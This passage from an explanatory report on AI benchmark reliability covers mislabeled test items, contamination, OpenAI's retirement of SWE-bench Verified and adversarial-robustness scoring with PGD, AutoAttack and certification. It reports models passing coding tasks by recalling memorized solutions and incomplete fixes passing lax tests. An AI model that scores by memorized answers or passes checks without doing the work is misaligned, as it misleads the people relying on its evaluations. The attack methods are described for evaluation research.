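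According to Engstrom and colleagues, other replications followed the same pattern. Accuracy tended to fall on the new test, but gains on the old test carried over to the new one at about the same rate or better, with little sign that researchers had just fitted their models to the old items. Rankings are therefore more reliable than the scores themselves, provided the models are far enough apart. The models that Recht and colleagues tested scored from 21% to 83% on the original images, a range wide enough that their overall order was unlikely to change much. At the top, the first-placed model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new images after rounding.

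### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, its answer key is wrong on 50 of them, and models never match those wrong answers by chance. A model that knows 70% of the material loses 285 marks for its own mistakes on the other 950 questions and 50 because of errors in the key. A model that knows 99% loses only about 10 for its own mistakes, but the same 50 because of the key. A perfect model scores 95%, and a model could only score higher by giving some of the key's wrong answers. Wrong labels therefore have little effect on the comparison of weak models but can dominate it once models are strong.

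Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a recent relabeling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that judged 11.1% of the original labels wrong. An earlier relabeling judged 15.7% wrong, and the two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images. Guo ran 66 image classifiers and examined the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of the images on which the relabelers reached a verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object, which is what a test designer would hope to find among them.

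This complicates the common practice of building a harder test from items that current models fail. One such test, ImageNet-Hard, takes some of its images from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among their accepted answers. Its leaderboard changed little, however, when Guo rescored the models on those images against the objects actually present. The best model's accuracy changed by one point, and the top ten moved by at most two places. Careful checking by people helps limit such errors. ImageNet-A is also built from items that models fail, and Guo estimated that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

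Relabeling every item by hand is too expensive for most tests, so auditors look for suspicious items first. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use the ability-and-difficulty formula above, which implies that models that do well overall should be more likely to get any given question right. When weak models pass a question and strong models fail it, a human expert reviews it. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions flagged this way were faulty. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, cleaning up the questions moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place, a far bigger change than any in the ImageNet replication.

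A flag is only a reason to check a question. The method assumes that a test measures one ability, so it can flag a sound question about an unusual skill. It can also flag a sound question that is difficult. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a related method flagged six GPQA questions because, on each question, weaker models guessed at random while stronger ones chose the same wrong answer, which the question writers had included to tempt people.

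AI agents now do some of the searching for faulty test items. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The figure was 13.2% for mathematics and above 41% for medicine and for AI safety. People checked 56 of these findings, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. The true share of faulty tasks could therefore be well below 25.7%, unless the agent also missed many. An automated audit in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) flagged 279 of 1,047 items (26.6%) in a test of medical calculations.

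Removing suspect questions from a benchmark is an imperfect repair. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses an audit of twelve benchmarks by Balepur and colleagues, in which dropping badly written questions changed the model rankings more than dropping questions at random. But the remaining questions may differ in subject and difficulty, which could also explain the change. Correcting the questions and retesting every model would give stronger evidence that the flaws affected the rankings. However, when Balepur and colleagues had language models rewrite faulty questions, 56% to 68% of the new versions contained a new flaw.

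Grading can fail even when the answer key is right. *The Metanym Game* (2026) reports a run of GPQA Diamond with a cap on the length of each reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out its reasoning first and often hit the cap before it reached an answer. The grading program could not read 103 of the 198 replies and marked them all wrong, so the model scored 41%, with 82 right answers. Among the replies the program could read, 86% were right. The testers raised the cap and asked the unreadable questions again, but anyone who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

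### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test questions or their answers. It violates Freiesleben and Zezulka's first condition for generalizing from a score, that the test data be independent of the system. It is also more serious than the tuning that worried the ImageNet researchers, because a model that has memorized an answer can give it without the skill being tested.

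Outsiders can rarely search a developer's training data, so auditors rely on indirect signs that a model has seen a test. Finding a question on the internet shows that the developer could have collected it, but not that it did. Another sign is a difference in scores between test items that resemble known training text and items that don't. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% on two popular coding tests. Memorization would produce such gaps, but they would also appear if common problems tended to be easier. A cleaner method is to use questions written after the model's training ended. Testers can also ask a model to recite the test.

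### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

All of these problems came together in SWE-bench, the best-known test of AI programming. It gives a model a real bug report or change request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The model writes a change, and the grading program runs tests the model has not seen, mostly taken from the human programmers' own fix. The model gets the point only if every test passes. (A later section covers whether a maintainer would accept the code.) OpenAI knew that some of the tasks were unfair, so it had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified.

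In February 2026 it told other developers to stop using the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had crept from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asks whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI picked out 138 tasks, 27.6% of the test, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

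| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the task never mentions | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task never asks for | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description, so a programmer who solves the problem and calls the function something else fails. Another task describes only one of three bugs that the original programmers fixed together, but its tests check all three.

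The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it is not an estimate for the whole test. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If those tasks cannot be solved from the description alone, a model with no other information could not score much above 84%. The leading models scored about three points below that.

Some models were passing tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini did it from a task's identification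 number alone, which is stronger evidence of memorization than GPT-5.2's best-known recitation. In that case, the prompt had said that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, so a good programmer could guess most of the fix. However, the real fix also covers a missing password, which GPT-5.2 included.

OpenAI was judging a test on which its own products competed, so outside evidence is useful. Wang and colleagues found that their auditing agent flagged both of OpenAI's example tasks without access to the announcement. People fully confirmed 23 of a sample of 25 major faults that the agent reported in SWE-bench Verified, and removing the tasks it flagged raised average scores by 9.9%.

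OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, models were passing at least a third of the broken ones. Memorization could explain some of these passes. Lax grading could explain others, because human reviewers judged that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Faults in a test can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and the total doesn't show which has happened.

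Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI for publishing its conclusions from both audits without saying what was wrong with each task, and proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes a second score on any cleaner subset. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) goes further and calls for evaluators to publish each question with each model's response, because an average score hides both faulty and memorized questions. Published questions, however, end up in training data. NIST took the opposite approach in July 2026, launching a program that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Withholding the data protects against memorization but also keeps outsiders from checking the answer key. Wang and colleagues could find the "get_annotation" fault only because the task and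 its tests were public.

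## How is resistance to deliberate attack turned into a score?

When a test attacks a system, the score depends on how good the attack is as well as how robust the system is. A weak attack makes a vulnerable system look robust, and many published robustness scores have been far too high for this reason.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a system gets it wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes how changes too small for a person to notice can fool an accurate image classifier with high probability. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers built to resist such changes, lists one ordinary model for comparison, which gets 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures right and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

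### What the attacker may do

Testers first choose a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, assume a white-box attacker, who has a complete copy of the model. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and look at the output. In both cases the attacker may change a picture by no more than a fixed amount, the perturbation budget, written ε. (Attacks on chatbots work through words and need other rules, which a later section covers.)

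Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Researchers measure the size of a change in four main ways:

- ℓ0 is how many of the numbers change.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
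- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one number.

They usually rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every number move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. With the distance and the budget filled in, the worst-case formula from the first section becomes

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\lVert x'-x_i\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i].$$

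The pictures within distance ε of the original make up an ℓp ball. The next section covers whether they all still show the same thing.

An attack can stay within the budget for one distance and far exceed the budget for another. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench allows 8/255 in its ℓ∞ ranking and 0.5 in its ℓ2 ranking. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the ℓ2 size of that change is 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single number by 127/255 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget.

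### How an attack searches

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each of an image's 3,072 numbers. Croce and colleagues note that finding the exact robust accuracy is intractable in general, even for a single-layer network. Testers therefore rely on attacks, and the standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD).

PGD uses the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Training changes the model to lower the loss. PGD leaves the model alone and changes the picture to raise it:

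1. Start from the original picture or from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction to move each number in order to raise the loss.
3. Move every number a small step α in that direction.
4. Pull back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the range from 0 to 255.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the steps run out, and check whether the model now gives a wrong answer.

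For an ℓ∞ budget, one round of this is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right),$$

where *L* is the loss and Π stands for the pulling back in step 4. Take a color value of 100, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stays at 108. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of size ε and stops.

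The loss can have many peaks inside the ball, and PGD might stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. It reached many different peaks, but they were all of very similar height. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training pictures and adjusts the model to classify the attacked versions correctly. Their CIFAR-10 model scored 46% against the strongest attacks they tried.

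PGD was much less reliable on other people's defenses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of its failures to the fixed step size and others to the usual loss, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the model's decisions, but the probability of its chosen answer rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. When Croce and Hein divided one published model's scores by a constant, PGD found many more pictures that the model misclassified.

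### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence:

- The first is PGD with cross-entropy and an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the budget and halves whenever progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best picture so far.
- The second is the same search with a loss built from ratios of score differences, which multiplying the scores does not affect. It aims at nine wrong answers in turn.
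- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. It is a black-box attack and uses no gradients, so a developer cannot stop it by making them vanish.

Each attack runs only on the pictures on which the earlier attacks failed, and the model gets credit for a picture only if all four attacks fail. The user has nothing to tune, which removes one common cause of weak attacks.

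Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers on defenses. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 model scored 89.48% against the cross-entropy attack and 0% against the attack with the other loss. Another was reported to score 66.9%, compared with 47% for Mądry and colleagues' model. Under AutoAttack they scored 27% and 44%, which reversed their order.

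AutoAttack can also be too weak. In its original evaluation, a defense called k-Winners-Take-All had a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, FAB did not fool the model on any image it had originally classified correctly, but Square Attack lowered its accuracy to 20.44%, and all four together lowered it to 18.50%. RobustBench now lists 7.40%, because someone later ran Square Attack with 30 restarts.

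### The leaderboard

RobustBench's best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ distance and ε = 8/255. In April 2026 the top score was 73.71%, for a 2024 model trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images. That model classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 74.97% under AutoAttack, but its model was not on the leaderboard.

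The leaderboard also has a column for the lowest score that any attack has produced, and it ranks models by that column. *MeanSparse* (2024) proposes adding an operation to a finished model that blocks small variations in its internal signals. This raised the 73.71% model's AutoAttack score to 75.28%. Then someone tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defense. It replaced the new operation with a smoother one when computing gradients, and the score fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without the operation. Adding the operation to an older model raised its score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an adaptive attack lowered it to 68.94%. Another entry dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers showed it pictures made to fool the model it was based on.

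*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls the 75.28% model the most robust because it uses the AutoAttack column. The paper mainly examines how much accuracy defended models lose on unaltered pictures. The 98 defended models in this ranking average 87.49% on such pictures, 12 points below the 99.5% record for an undefended model and about 7.6 points below undefended models of the same or similar design. Even the ten most robust models are nearly 6 points below the record, and the top model on the leaderboard makes about a dozen times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the record holder.

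Comparing defended models with the record is harsh on them, because the best undefended models often also differ in design and training data. RobustBench's own undefended example is smaller than the top defended model and was trained without synthetic data, and it scores only about one point higher on unaltered pictures. A buyer still needs to know a model's accuracy both on unaltered pictures and under attack, because a system that makes more mistakes every day in order to resist attacks may be the worse choice if attacks are rare.

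### Measured scores and proved scores

Because a stronger attack might succeed where the tester's failed, a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Certified accuracy counts only the items for which someone has proved that no allowed change can alter the correct answer. It is a lower bound, because the model may also resist attack on items where the proof fails:

$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{measured}.$$

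The two bounds can be very close. One RobustBench entry has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and a measured accuracy of 32.64%, so no future attack can lower its score by more than 0.4 points. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The results are better on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where a model built for certification had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and a measured accuracy of 93.96%. Croce and Hein found that it was also the most resistant of the MNIST models they attacked.

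Proofs that work through a network layer by layer become difficult when the network is large. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and has the classifier label them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label with the most votes. If an attacker shifts the original picture slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts slightly too. The old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much, and a large enough majority must remain a majority.

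Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far the majority reaches. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p_A* the winning label's share of the votes and *p_B* the runner-up's. The answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.64, and a vote of 70% to 30% gives 0.26. If the budget is 0.5 and both answers are correct, only the first picture counts toward certified accuracy. The second may be just as safe in reality, but the vote is too close to prove it.

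Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures against ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.5. No other certification method had worked on pictures of this size, but the allowed change is tiny. Spread evenly over a picture of the usual 224 × 224 pixels, it shifts each color value by about a third of one step. The vote shares are also estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate holds with high probability, not certainty. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, which must label many copies of each picture to give one answer. According to *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024), the basic method also requires training a model from scratch.

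Smoothed classifiers rarely appear in the same table as RobustBench models. Croce and colleagues exclude from RobustBench any model whose answers involve chance, that has zero gradients, or that solves an optimization problem for each input, because standard attacks tend to overestimate the robustness of such models. They also leave out lower bounds on robustness, which are often far too low for models not trained for certification.

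### More than one budget

Suppose testers know, for each of five pictures, the smallest ℓ∞ change that fools a model. For model A the distances are 0, 9, 9, 9 and 9, in 255ths, and for model B they are 2, 4, 12, 16 and 20. A distance of 0 means that the model gets the unaltered picture wrong. The robust accuracy at any budget is the share of pictures with a distance greater than ε:

| ε (in 255ths) | Model A | Model B |
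|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 0% | 60% |
| 18 | 0% | 20% |

Model A leads by 20 points at the standard budget of 8 but trails by 60 at 10, because attacks slightly larger than 8 succeed on four of its five pictures. Training against attacks of one size could produce a model like A, and a score at that size would miss its weakness against slightly larger attacks.

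Plotting the score at every budget gives a robustness curve. If *dᵢ* is the smallest fooling distance for picture *i*, the curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[d_i > \varepsilon].$$

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) estimated such curves for 30 models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures for each. It used minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model and so give the whole curve at once, whereas AutoAttack gives one point per run.

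When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. When they varied the ℓ∞ budget, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of this movement is probably noise, since several models are within a point of each other and 1,000 pictures can't separate them reliably. The ℓ∞ result is also weaker evidence against the standard budget than it appears, because only one pair of models had ℓ∞ curves that crossed beyond that budget. Most of the reordering must therefore happen at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unaltered pictures has more influence.

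Changing how distance is measured has a much larger effect. The CIFAR-10 model that did best under ℓ∞ came 13th, 14th and 16th of 20 under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. It kept 66.5% accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ budget but only 7.8% under ℓ1 with a budget of 12, enough to turn twelve of a picture's 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. A model trained against ℓ1 attacks did better under ℓ1 (51.7%) than under ℓ∞ (35.5%). RobustBench has no ranking for ℓ0 or ℓ1, so readers would not learn from it that its leading models may be weak against changes to a few pixels.

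### Stronger attacks, and an index without ε

Scionis and colleagues also tried to build a better set of attacks. From a pool of seven methods they assembled an ensemble step by step, each time adding whatever improved the result most for its cost. They measured cost in queries, which are passes through the model, and set limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 per picture. They chose the ensembles on 17 of the models and compared them with AutoAttack on the other 13. With 12,000 queries, the results were:

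| Distance | Ensemble at least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard ε | Average score at the standard ε, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower score means a stronger attack. The ensemble is clearly better under ℓ2, but AutoAttack stays slightly ahead in RobustBench's main setting, with at most 6,691 queries on these models. The whole-curve comparison favors the ensemble because Scionis and colleagues designed the ensemble to do well over whole curves, and because they had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets and drawing straight lines between the results.

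The proposed Defense Optimality Index ranks models without requiring a choice of ε. It divides the area under a model's robustness curve by the area under the best curve the pool of models could produce together, using the model that is hardest to fool on each picture. The area under a curve equals the average fooling distance, which is 7.2 for A and 10.8 for B. If both models' distances are listed in the same picture order, the larger distance for each picture is 2, 9, 12, 16 and 20, with an average of 11.8. Dividing each model's average by 11.8 gives an index of 61% for A and 92% for B.

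The index still reflects a choice about budgets, because it gives every ε the same weight up to the point where the best curve reaches zero. B therefore gets as much credit for resisting changes between 15 and 20 as it would for changes between 0 and 5. Someone whose opponents can change a picture by at most 8 should prefer A, despite its lower index. Scionis and colleagues recognize that the area doesn't show where on the curve a model is strong, and advise users to look at the part that matters for their case. A model's index can also change when a better model is added to the pool, so they have published a fixed pool for comparison.

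A more serious limit is that all seven methods rely on gradients. Many early defenses got inflated scores by obscuring gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles can't properly test such defenses. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, for these cases. Against the k-Winners-Take-All defense, Square Attack lowered accuracy more than any of AutoAttack's three gradient attacks.

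### Why keep a standard setting?

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticizes the standard setting. It argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detection programs can spot nearly all of AutoAttack's pictures, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. It also argues that results on pictures as small as CIFAR-10's carry over poorly to larger ones, which is a good reason not to read 73.71% as a forecast for a real camera. The detection argument is weaker, since AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors. Testing how well a classifier and a detector work together would require attacking both at once.

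Researchers still rely on this setting. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test of its kind. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) uses it at 8/255 and reports that FAB and Square Attack found nothing that the two PGD variants had missed. For models that don't obscure their gradients, the measured score may therefore be close to their true robustness, although only a certificate could confirm this.

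Croce and colleagues defend a fixed test mainly because it is reliable. They rerun the evaluation themselves instead of accepting developers' figures, and they invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. Because the budget has stayed the same, readers can also follow progress over time, from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model to 73.71% for the leader in 2026. They call resistance to small ℓp changes a necessary part of robustness but do not claim that the score is sufficient, and they publish a separate ranking for blur and other ordinary damage.

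Fixing the budget also prevents developers from choosing the one that favors their model. Otherwise, A's developers could report the result at 8 and B's developers the result at 10, and both could truthfully say that their model scored higher.

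## Does resistance to small perturbations match human judgement?

A robustness test assumes that no change within the budget alters the right answer. If an attack turns a picture of a horse into something most people would call a dog, a model is marked wrong for answering "dog" and right for answering "horse". Whether this happens depends on the size of the budget and on what people see, so researchers have had to show attacked pictures to people.

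### Too sensitive or too invariant

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes after a small change that makes no difference to a person, as in an ordinary adversarial example. It is too invariant if a small change turns the picture into something else but the model's answer stays the same. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but robust models still classify it as a 3.

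A single budget could rule out both mistakes if distance between pictures followed their meaning. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every picture is closer to all the pictures that share its label than to any picture that doesn't. For a picture *x*, any *x₁* with the same label and any *x₂* with a different one, this means

$$\text{dist}(x,x_1) < \text{dist}(x,x_2).$$

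The ℓp distances match human judgement of similarity poorly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person, but for most pictures is a large change by any of these measures.

The smallest change that makes people give picture *x* a different label has size ε\*(*x*). This size varies from picture to picture, but a benchmark allows changes up to the same size ε for all of them. If ε is smaller than ε\*(*x*), a model can pass the test and still fail on larger changes that don't alter the picture's meaning. If ε is larger, a model that passes must mislabel at least one picture within ε of *x*.

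Finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the original task. With an aligned distance for handwritten digits, a program could take one labelled example of each digit and give every new picture the label of the nearest example. It would never make a mistake, because the nearest example under an aligned distance has the right label by definition. Testers therefore have to use a crude distance and keep the perturbation budget small enough that the distance's flaws do little harm.

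### A certificate for the wrong answer

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist large changes. With a limit of 0.4, each pixel can change by up to 40% of the range from black to white, about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

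The program succeeded on 37% of its digits and the researcher on 88%. All of the people agreed on 98 of 100 untouched digits, so carelessness alone does not explain these results.

A model with a certified accuracy of 87% at this budget gave the program's 100 images their original label 96% of the time, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the hand-made images it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificate was correct, but it guaranteed only that the model's answer would not change, and on most of these images the answer should have changed. If the 50 hand-altered digits are typical, at least 75% of all digits are covered by the certificate even though someone could turn them into a different digit within the budget, so the model's worst-case accuracy against human labels could be no higher than 25%.

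An undefended network agreed with the new label on 51% of the program's images that had changed people's minds, compared with 8% to 27% for five robust models. Training against larger perturbation budgets reduced the agreement further.

Such a model can still score well on the ordinary test because MNIST contains clues that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset and is hard to disguise even with a budget of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes an 8. (A later section covers such shortcuts.) When Tramèr and colleagues added shifted and rotated digits to the training data, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained for large budgets still agreed less often than the undefended model.

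Nobody tests photographs with a budget of 0.4, so the experiment shows that the problem is possible but not that it occurs at the standard budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues point to earlier work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the standard budget, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

### Attacked photographs that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, built the 73.71% model that leads RobustBench's main ranking. They also wanted to know how far more computing power could take the same approach. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with formulas such as

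$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the model and dataset grow, but *E* remains. Even with perfect synthetic images, the fitted curves level off at a robust accuracy near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best model needed. The 90% is therefore a very long extrapolation.

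To explain the missing 10%, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled their best model. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled them. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the model, because the attack had produced a recognizable picture of something else. The rest no longer showed anything clear.

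On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 pictures correctly. If they also labelled every picture the model got right correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit of the scaling curves. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The match between the two 90% figures is less impressive than it looks. People also mislabelled some of the same pictures before the attack, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. The attack was aimed at the model, and one aimed at people might have fooled them more often. Bartoldson and colleagues also looked only at the model's failures. Some of the other 7,371 attacked pictures may now look like a different class even though the model kept the old label, which would be the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST.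 Still, the 727 pictures are direct evidence that a perfect score at 8/255 would not mean perfect vision, but the gap between today's models and people is too large for invalid pictures to explain all of it.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2024 a team that included Tramèr reported breaking a defense that combines a network's judgements at several resolutions. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack had started each round from the previous round's output, so a perturbation meant to stay within 8/255 could grow to 160/255 over 20 rounds. The attackers acknowledged the mistake. When Fort, who had co-designed the defense, kept the attack within 8/255, some of the pictures that fooled the model also fooled people. A lecture audience mostly took an altered picture of a house for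 a road and one of the sea for a mountain. Those two pictures were selected, and the audience had only a few classes to choose from, so the demonstration doesn't show how common such cases are.

People can also notice a change without changing their answer. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), they correctly picked out more than 80% of pictures attacked at 8/255. Even a large change can leave people's answers the same, which is the converse of Fort's cases. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test that placed visible geometric masks over photographs. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while several models' accuracy fell sharply from the easy level on.

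### What a network counts as a cat

Unlike these studies, which all start from real pictures, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a particular class. They did this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary network, the images it confidently classified as cats looked like static, and the images of a class varied in about 3,060 directions, out of a maximum of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 pictures. Real photographs of a class varied in only about 10 or 20, depending on the measure.

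The volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension, which is why Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential. They suggest that this mismatch explains adversarial examples. If the images a network calls "cat" fill almost the whole space, then every photograph of a dog is close to one of them. If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have classes with fewer dimensions, and this held across 18 networks. Even the most robust networks had classes of about 250 dimensions, by the measure that gives 10 for photographs. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, the search produced recognizable dogs, horses and deer.

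This is the best evidence so far that robust training brings a network closer to human perception but still leaves a large gap. The causal claim is harder to establish, because a high dimension may be partly another symptom of fragility. If a network is easy to fool, the search ends after a tiny change, and the image is still almost the noise it started from, which varies in every direction. The human side of the comparison is also narrow, because it includes photographs of cats but not the sketches, cartoons and grainy pictures that people would also recognize as cats.

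### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

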